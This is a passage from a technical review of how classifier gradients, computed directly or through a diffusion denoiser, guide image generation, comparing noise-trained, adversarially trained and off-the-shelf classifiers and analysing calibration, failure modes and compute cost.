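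The theorem is close to a restatement, since a function that doesn't change in a direction has no gradient in that direction. It is harder to explain why training that penalises every direction equally should mostly remove the off-manifold part of the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues split the penalty on the squared gradient length into a part along the manifold and a part across it. The classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing that part raises the classification loss, while the part across the manifold can shrink without raising the loss on the training images. They acknowledge that this explanation is not rigorous.

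If the argument is right, off-manifold sensitivity should fall first as the penalty grows, and accuracy should drop only once on-manifold sensitivity falls too. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including noise training and a penalty on gradient length, each at many strengths. They estimated 128 tangent directions at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then perturbed the images along or across those directions and measured how much the output changed.

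With little or no regularisation, the classifiers were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it. Srinivas and colleagues call these three regimes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness.

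They also quantified alignment, which most of this literature does not, by comparing each classifier's gradient with a diffusion model's score. They used LPIPS, which measures visual similarity from the internal activations of an image classifier. The similarity rose with regularisation, peaked in the middle regime and then declined. Adversarially trained classifiers followed the same pattern on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, so more robustness does not always mean better-aligned gradients.

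Srinivas and colleagues use the score as a standard for image-like gradients, and they appear to evaluate it at clean photographs. There, x̂ − x is the detail that the denoiser would smooth away, which looks more like edges and texture. The score of a noisy image looks like noise. Before measuring any similarities, they chose the noise levels at which the score looked best.

These classifiers contain no denoiser, yet their gradients resemble a score, so finding the same resemblance in the chain's gradients would not show that the denoiser supplied the score. It also would not show that the gradient is right for the class. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, they compared the sum of the gradients for all ten classes with the unconditional score, and summing removes most of what distinguishes one class from another. They say that the gradients of an ideal classifier would be a better standard,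 but that they had no access to them.

### Does the gradient ignore the background?

Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the data manifold from what they call the signal manifold. They divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the pixels that are independent of it. For an ideal classifier,

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j).

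The distractor contributes the same amount to every class-conditional score, so it cancels, and the gradient contains only the signal.

This suggests a difference from the chain, where J is the same for all labels and keeps any direction in which the plausible clean images vary, including changes to the background. If an off-the-shelf classifier responds slightly to the background, training the denoiser does not discourage that response. Noise training and adversarial training do, because sensitivity to a distractor makes the classifier less robust without helping it classify.

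To test this idea, Srinivas and colleagues placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. They didn't test a chain. They point out that the division breaks down for datasets with many varied classes, where backgrounds do predict labels, so it may not apply well to ImageNet.

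### Noise training without attacks

Earlier work had shown that alignment does not require adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images at σ = 0.5 by averaging its outputs over noise. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 gradient steps to raise the score of another class, letting the image change by an L2 distance of up to 40 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. For a 224 × 224 image, that limit corresponds to a typical change of about 0.1 per pixel value.

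With an ordinary network, the procedure produced a grainy version of the photograph, but with the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one, the images took on features of the target class. The synthesised images often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. At high σ the procedure tended to produce a single object, while at low σ it scattered features across the image.

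The pictures show the result of many steps rather than a single gradient, and each step used the average gradient over 20 noise draws. Kaur and colleagues found that one draw per step gave only slightly less developed images, such as a terrier with fewer ears. But 300 steps with one draw each still average over many draws, so this does not isolate the gradient at a single noisy image. Kaur and colleagues also don't show an ordinary network smoothed in the same way, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from noise training and how much from averaging.

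They then compared noise training with adversarial training of the smoothed classifier. Adversarial training was known to give much better certificates, but the pictures from the two methods looked about equally good. This fits the later finding that alignment does not simply increase with robustness.

### Adding attacks to noise training

Kawar and colleagues tested whether adding adversarial attacks to training on noisy images improves a classifier's gradients. They added noise at a random level to each ImageNet image, then attacked the noisy image in up to seven steps, changing it by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as the network misclassified the image, because full attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the network early in training. Their baseline was an existing classifier with the same architecture, trained on noisy images without attacks.

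In plots at several noise levels, the adversarially trained classifier's gradients showed clearer features of the object and less static than the noise-trained classifier's. The effect on generated images was smaller. When the classifiers guided a class-conditional diffusion model at 128 × 128 pixels, the FID was 2.97 with the noise-trained classifier and 2.85 with the adversarially trained one, compared with 5.91 without guidance. Switching from the noise-trained to the adversarially trained classifier raised precision, a measure of realism, from 0.78 to 0.82 and lowered recall, a measure of diversity, from 0.59 to 0.56. On CIFAR-10, their best FIDs were almost the same, at 7.62 and 7.58.

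In a survey with 200 pairs of images, 40.4% of 5,018 answers favoured the adversarially trained classifier and 32.4% favoured the baseline. Adversarial training therefore seems to improve the gradients somewhat beyond what noise training achieves, but noise training already provides most of the benefit of guidance.

One of the paper's theoretical arguments for adversarial training doesn't work. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observed that adding any function h(x) to all of a classifier's raw outputs changes the gradients of those outputs but not the classifier's loss or predictions. Kawar and colleagues conclude that ordinary training leaves the gradients unreliable, and that adversarial training prevents this because attacks depend on the gradients. But h(x) cancels in the softmax, so it changes neither the gradient of log p(y | x), which guidance uses, nor the gradient of the loss, which the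 attack follows. The observation is a problem for plots of raw-output gradients, including those of Srinivas and colleagues, but not for classifier guidance.

### A direct comparison with the chain

*GradCheck* compares noise-trained and clean-trained classifiers, each with and without a denoiser. Vaeth and colleagues made SportBalls, a dataset of 64 × 64 images that each show one of four balls on a white background. They trained two copies of a small classifier, one on clean images and one on noisy images. On noisy images, the clean-trained copy was 26.7% accurate, about as good as guessing, and the noise-trained copy was 64.1% accurate. Both exceeded 99% on clean images.

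They then used each classifier to steer an unconditional diffusion model towards baseballs. They rescaled the gradients to a standard length, so the comparison is mostly between their directions. In some runs they also applied Adam, an optimisation method that divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square.

| Classifier | Through the denoiser | Adam | Accuracy | FID |
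|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | no | no | 15.6% | 126.5 |
| Clean-trained | yes | no | 39.1% | 103.3 |
| Clean-trained | no | yes | 15.6% | 127.5 |
| Clean-trained | yes | yes | 85.9% | 24.3 |
| Noise-trained | no | no | 96.9% | 26.6 |
| Noise-trained | yes | no | 81.3% | 38.1 |
| Noise-trained | no | yes | 92.2% | 26.6 |
| Noise-trained | yes | yes | 78.1% | 34.5 |

For the clean-trained classifier, the denoiser alone helped a little, Adam alone did not help, and the two together worked about as well as noise training. A plausible explanation is that the chain's gradient contains a weak but consistent push towards the class, mixed with a larger part that changes from step to step. Adam's averaging keeps the push and cancels much of the rest, but without the denoiser the gradient has almost no consistent push. If this is right, J does not remove all of the changing part of the clean-trained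 classifier's gradient.

The denoiser made the noise-trained classifier worse. Vaeth and colleagues suggest that the denoiser over-regularises gradients that are already meaningful. The Jensen gap is another possible explanation. The noise-trained classifier estimates the class probability of the noisy image when used directly, but behind a denoiser it receives a blurry average and loses the advantage of having been trained on noisy images. The step size may also have contributed, since Vaeth and colleagues tuned it for the noise-trained classifier without a denoiser.

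Each row is based on only 64 generated images, so the noise-trained classifier's drop from 96.9% to 81.3% means 52 images instead of 62. That is probably more than chance, but differences of a few images mean little, and FID is unreliable with so few samples. Accuracy was also measured by the same classifier that guided the generation, so an adversarial example would count as a success. The low FID in the fourth row is some evidence that the images did look like baseballs.

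Vaeth and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the guidance at successive steps. It was high for the noise-trained classifier. For the clean-trained classifier it was close to zero, and adding the denoiser raised it. A gradient that always pointed in the same wrong direction would score 1, so high similarity does not show that the guidance is accurate. Adding both the denoiser and Adam to the noise-trained classifier made its guidance more consistent but produced worse images.

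### Averaging the gradient over sampling steps

In a follow-up, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025), Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues used far more samples and included CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, on which they trained classifiers to recognise the label "female". The clean-trained classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise schedule, but the same classifier stayed accurate on much noisier images when they were denoised first.

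To compare the gradients, they took the same image and the same noise at two neighbouring timesteps and computed

S_g = ‖∇f(x_t) − ∇f(x_{t−1})‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖.

This gradient sensitivity measures how much the gradient changes when the noise level changes slightly. The denoiser lowered it substantially for the clean-trained classifier, but not to the level of the noise-trained one. So a classifier can predict accurately on denoised images and still have less stable gradients than a noise-trained classifier.

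They then replaced each gradient with an exponential moving average,

ν_t = β ν_{t−1} + (1 − β) g_t,

where g_t is the new gradient and β = 0.99. This brought the sensitivity down to about the noise-trained level, especially in the less noisy half of the schedule. Adam made the sensitivity worse at high noise, because it magnifies gradients whose running variance is small.

The improvement in S_g is weaker evidence than it looks. Rearranging the formula gives ν_t − ν_{t−1} = (1 − β)(g_t − ν_{t−1}), so with β = 0.99 the average moves only 1% of the way towards each new gradient, and its sensitivity will be low almost regardless of what it averages. S_g also depends on the gradient's length, and J shortens gradients, so part of the denoiser's benefit may be a change of scale.

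The generated images are better evidence. On CelebA, Vaeth and colleagues generated 50,176 images for each setting and measured a class FID, which compares them only with real images of the target class. The clean-trained classifier failed to produce usable samples on its own. With the denoiser and the moving average, it reached a class FID of 13.9, the best of all the methods tested, including the noise-trained classifier.

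The method also worked on a version of SportBalls with three balls. Guidance raised the share of images that the classifier recognised as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1% and lowered the class FID from 155.2 to 18.5. On CelebA-HQ, which has larger face images, an existing diffusion model generated 1,024 images with guidance. The classifier assigned more than 99% of them to the target class, and the class FID fell by 7.5. Ordinary FID rose by 5.1, as expected when a model generates only one class.

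Besides cancelling noise, the moving average probably helps by weakening the guidance early on, when the image is still nearly pure noise and the classifier's gradient is least reliable. The average starts at zero, and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately don't correct for this, so after 100 of the 400 steps the weights on past gradients add up to only about 63%. A simple schedule that strengthens the guidance over time might achieve some of the same benefit, and the comparison does not separate the effect of weaker early guidance from that of noise cancellation.

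### Noise training does not always win

On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found the opposite order from *GradCheck*. They used each classifier to guide a diffusion model at 128 × 128 pixels and generated 10,000 images. A noise-trained classifier gave an FID of 8.27. An off-the-shelf ResNet gave 8.61 when it classified the noisy images and 7.17 when it classified the denoised ones. Their formula seems to take the gradient with respect to the denoised image, which would leave out J, so the result may support classifying denoised images but not using the chain's full gradient.

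Ma and colleagues explain the result through calibration, or how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The ResNet was better calibrated at high noise and the noise-trained classifier at low noise. Switching from the ResNet to the noise-trained classifier for the last 50 of 250 sampling steps lowered the FID further, to 6.94. Using the ResNet alone, with smoother activation functions, lowered it to 6.61.

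The difficulty of the task may explain the disagreement. Four balls on a white background are easy to learn even under noise, so the noise-trained classifier gets close to its ideal. ImageNet is much harder, and the noise-trained classifier that Sastry and colleagues tested on it was right on only 33.8% of test images, averaged over noise levels. Although a noise-trained classifier estimates the right quantity, an inaccurate one can do worse than a good classifier applied to a slightly wrong image.

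### Training on noisy and denoised images together

The denoising-augmented classifier of Sastry and colleagues combines the two approaches. The denoised image saves the classifier from learning to denoise, although in principle it adds no information, since the denoiser computes it from the noisy image. Accuracy on noisy test images rose from 54.8% to 57.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.8% to 36.1% on ImageNet.

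The generated images improved too. Compared with guidance from a classifier that sees only the noisy image, FID fell from 2.81 to 2.34 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.44 to 5.24 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison is cleaner because Sastry and colleagues trained both classifiers from scratch. For ImageNet, they added the new input to the published noise-trained classifier and trained it for 50,000 more steps, so some of the small gain could come from the extra training.

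They also blanked each input of the CIFAR-10 classifier in turn. Its accuracy dropped to 50.1% without the noisy image and to chance level without the denoised image. The network evidently relies mostly on the denoised image, but this is weak evidence of how much information each input contains. A classifier trained on noisy images alone reached 54.8%, so a network can learn to classify without the denoised image.

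These results don't show how an off-the-shelf classifier would behave. The denoising-augmented classifier was trained on denoised images at every noise level, so it could learn to handle their blur and to lower its confidence when they are ambiguous. Part of its gradient also bypasses J. The results therefore show that a denoiser can help a classifier trained to use it, but not that a denoiser can replace noise training.

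### Comparisons with adversarially trained classifiers

The appendix of *DiffAug* includes one comparison with adversarial training. Sastry and colleagues adapted Kawar and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier from 128 × 128 to 256 × 256 images with 50,000 further training steps, then used it for guidance. It reached an FID of 5.44, compared with 5.24 for the denoising-augmented classifier. Its images were more diverse (recall of 0.56 against 0.49) but less realistic (precision of 0.74 against 0.81). The adversarially trained classifier may have needed more training at the new size. The comparison also doesn't include an off-the-shelf classifier behind a denoiser.

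Work on counterfactual explanations comes closer, because it puts adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers behind the same denoiser. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Augustin and colleagues backpropagate through the denoised image in both cases. They use the adversarially trained classifier's gradient as it is, but add the cone projection described earlier for the ordinary classifier. This suggests that they didn't find the denoiser sufficient to make the ordinary gradient usable.

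The two gradients that the projection combines, one from the ordinary classifier and one from an adversarially trained one, also point in quite different directions. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that 97.7% of the angles between them, measured for 100 images over 100 timesteps, were larger than 60°. Random vectors passed through a filter like the one in *DiffAug* would typically be about 80° apart, so the two gradients may agree somewhat, but not much. If J determined the gradient's direction almost completely, they would be much more closely aligned.

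*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tests a classifier with random weights as a control. Its gradients carry no information about the target class, yet the method still did better on one measure of success with cone projection than without it. The paper attributes this to meaningful directions from the adversarially trained classifier. It also hypothesizes that the denoised estimate makes counterfactuals possible for ordinary classifiers.

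A direct test would place an off-the-shelf classifier and an adversarially trained one of the same architecture behind the same denoiser, without cone projection, and compare both gradients with an estimate of the exact class gradient. It should also include the adversarially trained classifier without a denoiser, at low noise levels where it still recognises the images. No published experiment seems to have done this, so it is unknown whether an off-the-shelf classifier behind a denoiser can match the gradients of an adversarially trained one.

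## When are the gradients unreliable?

Following the gradient through the denoiser and classifier can raise the classifier's score for the target class without producing the right image. The gradient also shrinks to almost nothing when the classifier is nearly certain, and it is less reliable at very low noise, at very high noise, and probably for images unlike the diffusion model's training images. Most of the evidence comes from guided image generation, which is a harsher test than plotting one gradient because a sampler follows the gradient for many steps and small errors in direction can add up.

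### Low loss, wrong image

Shen and colleagues guided an ImageNet diffusion model towards "indigo bird" with an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, backpropagating through the denoiser at each step. They compared the classifier's loss during two runs with its loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. Only one run produced the bird, but the loss in the other ended up about as low as for the photographs. Their proof that small steps lower the loss is consistent with both runs, because it does not cover the content of the image.

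They call a gradient misaligned if it lowers the loss without moving the image in the intended direction. To measure this, they scored guided images with both the ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. If an image has a low loss only under the ordinary network, the guidance has probably exploited that network's weaknesses. The table gives average losses over 1,000 images.

| Images | Loss, ordinary ResNet-50 | Loss, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
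|---|---|---|
| Guided by the ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 6.17 |
| The same, with random augmentation | 5.91 | 5.98 |
| Guided by the adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Real photographs | 5.91 | 5.93 |

These losses look odd, since a confident correct prediction normally has a loss near 0. The code probably applied the softmax twice. With 1,000 classes, the lowest possible loss would then be log(e + 999) − 1 ≈ 5.91, and the loss would be about 6.91 minus the probability of the target class. If so, the adversarially trained network gave the target class an average probability of about 74% on the images guided by the ordinary network, and 98% on real photographs. The averages don't show whether about a quarter of the guided images failed completely or most of them were slightly wrong.

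### Why steep classifiers mislead

Shen and colleagues blame the steepness of off-the-shelf classifiers. Suppose we average a loss ℓ over Gaussian noise, ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + σε)]. We can move the derivative from the loss to the Gaussian density, which gives

∇ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + σε) ε]/σ.

This formula contains the loss but not its derivative. If the loss never exceeds C in absolute value, the slope of ℓ̂ in any direction is at most C√(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8C/σ, however jagged ℓ is. They also bound how quickly the gradient can change, stating the bound as 2C/σ, but their proof gives 2C/σ².

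They use the result to explain why noise-trained classifiers guide better. The argument is a little loose, because a noise-trained classifier estimates an average over the clean images that could have produced x, not over extra noise added to x. But a similar limit holds for that average. As shown earlier, the slope of the true class probability along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ is at most √λ · sd/σ. The standard deviation of a probability cannot exceed 1/2, so the slope is at most √λ/(2σ). The chain has no such limit, because J multiplies whatever slope the classifier has at the denoised image.

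Shen and colleagues also show what different classifiers produce by themselves, starting from a random background and taking 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch". For the noise-trained classifier, they lowered its noise-level setting at each step. The noise-trained and adversarially trained classifiers both produced recognisable birds, with more vivid ones from the adversarially trained classifier. The off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

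This experiment used no denoiser, so the pictures show how much a denoiser would have to fix in an off-the-shelf classifier's gradients, but not whether it would fix it. Each picture also accumulates many steps, and a single gradient could look worse.

### Random augmentation

To reduce misalignment, Shen and colleagues make ten copies of the denoised image, randomly altering each by shifting it, resizing it, changing its colours or blanking out a patch. They backpropagate the loss for each copy and average the gradients. A small shift preserves the features of a goldfinch, but the erratic part of the gradient differs between copies, so averaging partly cancels it. Gaussian noise would also work in principle, but they argue that it would require an impractical number of copies because images have so many dimensions.

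We can see random augmentation as a rough correction for the chain's use of a single averaged image. The altered copies take the place of the plausible clean images, although some, such as a photograph with a missing patch, are not really plausible clean images.

In the table above, augmentation lowered the adversarially trained network's loss from 6.17 to 5.98, close to the 5.93 for real photographs. If the double-softmax reading is right, the average probability of the target class rose from about 74% to 93%. When the 1,000-step experiment was repeated with augmentation, the colour and shape of the birds began to appear.

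Their larger benchmarks are harder to interpret because they combine augmentation with the Polyak step size, which takes longer steps when the gradient is small. They added both to FreeDoM, an existing guidance method, and tested this on prompts for an ImageNet model. The average score for how well the images matched the prompts rose from 25.9 to 27.7. A larger version of the guiding network computed these scores, so it is harder for adversarial images to score well.

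On faces that had to match a segmentation map (a map of where the eyes, hair and so on should be), the Polyak step alone reduced the mismatch from 1,657 to 1,504. With augmentation added, the mismatch was 1,576, so augmentation seems to have made the match slightly worse. That isn't necessarily bad, because if the mismatch comes from the same network that guided the images, a very low value may partly reflect exploitation of that network. FID, which does not use the guiding network, improved from 38.7 to 33.3 with both changes. Shen and colleagues conclude that removing misaligned gradients completely requires training.

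### Blurred averages as inputs

An off-the-shelf classifier was trained on sharp photographs, but the denoiser gives it a blurred average of many possible photographs. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift. It grows as the noise increases, whether measured by perceptual distance (LPIPS) or by the pixel distance mentioned earlier.

They attribute the shift to the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise, but this is only part of the cause, because even a perfect denoiser would produce blurred averages. The expected squared distance between its output and the original is the total posterior variance, which equals σ² times the sum of J's eigenvalues. A better diffusion model can therefore reduce the shift but not eliminate it, so adapting the classifier makes more sense.

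Sastry and colleagues report that an unmodified ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of clean ImageNet test images correctly, but only 71.4% when they averaged its predictions over denoised copies at noise levels up to timestep 450. After training on denoised images, the figures were 76.0% and 75.1%, so the loss fell from 4.8 percentage points to 0.9.

Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier on harder examples. They add random noise to a training image, then adjust the noise, usually in a single gradient step, to increase the classifier's loss after denoising. On ImageNet, training on these examples gave better certified accuracy than training on randomly chosen denoised images.

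| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | 62% | 54% | 13% |
| Trained on random denoised images | 68% | 59% | 22% |
| Trained on worst-case denoised images | 74% | 64% | 29% |

They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each percentage point is one image. The order was the same on 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 (45.2%, 57.0% and 62.8%).

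Training on denoised images should in theory give better gradients, although none of these numbers measures a gradient. Suppose the denoiser is exact, the noise level is fixed and J has no zero eigenvalues. Moving the noisy image in a straight line then always moves the denoised image forward along that line, so different noisy images always have different denoised images, and the denoised image keeps all the information in the noisy one. An ideal classifier trained on denoised images would therefore learn the true probability p(y | x), and the chain's gradient would be the exact class gradient. In the earlier two-point example, this training would produce the straight-line classifier, for which the chain was exact.

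Real training falls short of this. Sastry and colleagues mix all noise levels without telling the classifier which one applies. Hedayatnia and colleagues choose the worst noise instead of drawing it at random, so their classifier doesn't learn the true probabilities. Still, the argument gives some reason to think that training on denoised images can correct the gradient as well as the labels.

Training on denoised images can also teach a classifier to be less confident about blurry images because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, the denoised images that have lost their original class tend to be the blurriest. They avoid multi-step denoising in training partly because it can produce a sharp image of the wrong class, with no blur to indicate the error. An off-the-shelf classifier hasn't been trained on denoised images, so it may be confident about a blurry one.

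### Near-certain predictions

Overconfidence directly shrinks the gradient. Let f_i be the classifier's raw output for class i and p_i the probability after the softmax. The gradient for the target class y is

∇ log p_y = (1 − p_y)(∇f_y − average of the other ∇f_i),

where the average weights each other class by its probability. At p_y = 0.5 the first factor is 0.5, but at 99.9% it is 0.001. J then multiplies this already tiny vector, and a sampler that adds the result to the score gets almost no guidance from it.

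Some shrinking is correct, because the exact class gradient also approaches zero as the true class probability approaches 1. But an overconfident classifier's gradient shrinks too early, which made the steep classifier's gradient in the two-point example more than 400 times too small at one point.

Noise-trained classifiers have the same problem. *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation* (2022) attributes it partly to training with labels that assign 100% probability to one class even when the image is very noisy. A network trained on limited data can memorise these labels, though with unlimited data they would do no harm because the best prediction would still be the true probability. The paper proposes strengthening the guidance according to the entropy of the prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) and penalising overconfidence in training.

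In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) tracked classifier confidence during guided sampling. The most confident quarter of the images had near-perfect confidence for most of the process, while the average rose more gradually. So the guidance can disappear earlier for some images than for others.

### Does better calibration help?

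To measure calibration, Ma and colleagues group predictions by confidence, compare confidence with accuracy in each group, and average the gap over the sampling steps. They propose using this calibration error to help choose a classifier, because the true gradient is too hard to measure. The table shows it alongside the FIDs described in the previous section, each computed from 10,000 images.

| Classifier and input | Calibration error | FID |
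|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained, noisy image | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| ResNet, noisy image | 0.36 | 8.61 |
| ResNet, denoised image | 0.28 to 0.35 | 7.17 |
| ResNet, then noise-trained for the last 50 steps | 0.28 | 6.94 |
| ResNet with smoother activations, denoised image | 0.07 | 6.61 |

Lower calibration error mostly goes with lower FID, but the relationship is weak. The ResNet on noisy images was better calibrated than the noise-trained classifier but gave a worse FID. The paper also reports three different calibration errors (0.28, 0.34 and 0.35) for what appears to be the same ResNet setting, a spread nearly as large as the apparent benefit of denoising. The smoother activation functions also change the classifier's gradients directly, so better calibration may not be why the images improved.

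In theory, too, a classifier with accurate probabilities can have inaccurate gradients, as the previous section explained, and ordinary training does not ensure the smoothness that Ma and colleagues' theorem requires. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) argues that low classification error does not guarantee accurate gradients either.

Javid and colleagues tested the effect of calibration more directly by adding a smooth version of the calibration error to the loss while fine-tuning a noise-trained classifier. FID, averaged over three runs, fell from 6.15 to 5.94. Precision rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Calibration therefore seems to help only a little.

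### Keeping the gradient from vanishing

Changing the guidance formula had a larger effect. Ma and colleagues noticed that the classifier's gradient for a dog faded over the last 50 of 250 sampling steps. They replaced log p_y with

τ₁f_y − log Σ_i exp(τ₂f_i),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are temperatures. Setting both to 1 gives the usual log probability. With τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 0.5, half of ∇f_y remains even when the classifier is completely certain. The dog's outline then became clearer towards the end instead of fading, and FID fell from 6.20 to 5.27.

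This change makes the extra guidance depend on a part of the network that training doesn't determine. The arbitrary function of the image that worried Kawar and colleagues cancels from the usual log probability, but not when the two temperatures differ. The extra guidance works well for this ResNet, but another classifier with identical predictions could give different guidance.

With all their changes combined, Ma and colleagues reached an FID of 2.36 with a ResNet-50 and 2.19 with a ResNet-101, compared with 2.97 for the noise-trained classifier, using 50,000 images each. Javid and colleagues lowered the ResNet-101 figure to 2.13 by penalising the difference between the classifier's prediction and a fixed distribution that gives about 10% to the target class and spreads the rest evenly. This makes the classifier less confident, so the ordinary gradient doesn't vanish.

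Both papers use the classifier's gradient at the denoised image and leave out J. Their remedies should also work when J is included, since J cannot restore a gradient that has vanished, but these experiments don't test that. The diffusion model was also class-conditional, so the classifier only had to strengthen a class that the model was already generating.

### Too little noise

As the noise falls, J lets finer patterns through, so the classifier's response to fine texture, including its erratic part, stays almost unchanged. In the two-variance example, the filtered gradient was still 68° from the data direction at σ = 0.1.

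Even if the data lie exactly on a manifold, any erratic behaviour along it remains. The classifier also receives an almost unaltered photograph, which helps its accuracy but means that the denoiser and classifier together behave much like the classifier alone.

### Too much noise

At very high noise, J no longer depends on the particular image, as shown earlier. The denoised image also approaches the dataset's average, so the chain evaluates the classifier's gradient at nearly the same grey blur for every input. The exact class gradient also stops depending on the image, so this isn't necessarily an error, but such a gradient cannot explain a decision about a particular photograph.

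Networks that predict the noise have a further problem, because the cancellation described earlier must be almost exact at high noise. In the two-variance example with σ = 10, the correct filtered gradient is (0.038, 0.0005). If the network's derivative is 1% too small in the second coordinate, the gradient becomes (0.038, 0.05), which points 53° away from the data direction instead of 0.7°.

*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) makes a similar argument. It estimates that close to pure noise, a model that predicts the noise is about 10,000 times as likely as one that predicts the clean image to give an adversarial gradient, meaning one that points more than 90° away from the true direction of improvement. This number comes from upper bounds on the size of J, so it isn't a literal ratio of probabilities, because making a gradient longer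 doesn't change its direction. But the bounds identify a real weakness, since dividing by a very small signal magnifies the network's errors.

### Is there a useful range?

Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of the chain's gradient across noise levels, so its useful range must be inferred from indirect evidence. In the face experiments of Vaeth and colleagues, the classifier trained on clean images was useless without the denoiser by σ ≈ 0.55 on the diffusion model's pixel scale.

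Sastry and colleagues' denoised ImageNet images stay fairly close to the originals below timestep 350 but drift far from them above 700. On the usual linear schedule, those timesteps correspond to σ ≈ 1.6 and σ ≈ 12. A reasonable starting range for photographs is therefore a σ of about 0.5 to 1.6, or 0.25 to 0.8 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The range probably depends on image size. Averaging 8 × 8 blocks of pixels turns a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 one and divides the noise by eight, so large images remain recognisable at noise levels that would ruin small ones. The range should also depend on the classes, because the details that distinguish two breeds of terrier disappear at much lower noise levels than the coarse shapes that distinguish a dog from a car. The medium noise level that suited the score differences in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*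 may not be best for the chain, which also involves an off-the-shelf classifier.

### Features missing from the diffusion model's training data

The exact J describes how images vary in the diffusion model's training data, which may differ from the images we want to classify. A feature that never appears in that data has no posterior variance, so an exact denoiser would remove it from the gradient, even if the classifier relies on it.

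The chain responds strongly to a rare feature only once the noisy image shows it quite clearly. Suppose two possible clean images are 4σ apart and only one has the feature. When they are equally common, J multiplies the gradient by 4 at the midpoint between them, as calculated earlier. If only one training image in 1,000 has the feature, the posterior variance at the midpoint is 16σ² × 0.001 × 0.999, and J multiplies the gradient by only 0.016, 250 times less. The factor still reaches 4, but only about 93% of the way from the image without the feature to the one with it.

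This behaviour is correct if the feature really is that rare. It becomes an error when the classifier is used on images that differ from the diffusion model's training data. For example, a hospital might use a diffusion model trained mostly on healthy patients to explain a classifier of rare diseases. The denoised image may omit the sign of disease, and the gradient may barely respond to it.

These predictions assume an exact denoiser, and there is little direct evidence for them. A trained network can generalise to features it has rarely seen, and its J is only approximately a covariance matrix. The accuracy gains that Sastry and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 on corrupted photographs suggest that denoising pulls unfamiliar images towards the training distribution. This removes unwanted corruption from the photographs, but it could also remove a real feature that the diffusion model hasn't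 learned.

Shen and colleagues describe a case that looks like a failure on rare features. FreeDoM could not turn faces to the left within 50 steps when the unguided model mostly produced faces turned to the right. The Polyak step size solved the problem, so the diffusion model could evidently generate left-facing faces. This is consistent with the calculation for rare features, which predicts a gradient that is too small but points in a useful direction. However, they attribute the failure to slow convergence and do not report how common each pose was in the training data. A cleaner test would train two diffusion models, one on data that includes a given class and one on data without it, and compare the gradients of the same classifier applied to each model's denoised output.

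## What do the gradients cost, and can the pass back through the denoiser be avoided?

For the two ImageNet networks that Carlini and colleagues combined, computing a gradient through the chain takes about four times as much arithmetic as computing one through the classifier alone. The simplest way to avoid the pass back through the denoiser is to leave out its Jacobian, J, but this also removes the filtering that makes the gradient look like an image. A second forward pass through the denoiser can replace the backward pass, but this mainly saves memory, and it gives the chain's gradient only if J is symmetric.

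### Counting the work

Computing the chain's gradient takes four passes, forward through the denoiser and the classifier, then backward through the classifier and the denoiser. When the weights are fixed, a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, because each layer multiplies once by the transpose of its forward-pass matrix. Training adds about one more pass to compute the gradient with respect to the weights.

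Carlini and colleagues' denoiser works on 256 × 256 images, and one forward pass through a nearly identical model takes about 1,120 billion multiply-add operations (Peebles and Xie, 2022). The classifier, BEiT, splits a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 patches and applies most of its 305 million weights to each, which takes about 310 billion operations. Attention, which compares the patches with each other, adds about 50 billion. The table gives the resulting estimates for one image.

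| Gradient | Denoiser passes | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, as in a noise-trained classifier of this size | none | 0.7 |
| Classifier's gradient at x̂, leaving out J | 1 forward | 1.8 |
| Chain | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3.0 |
| Chain, recomputing activations to save memory | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4.1 |
| Chain, averaged over 20 noise draws | 20 forward, 20 backward | 59 |

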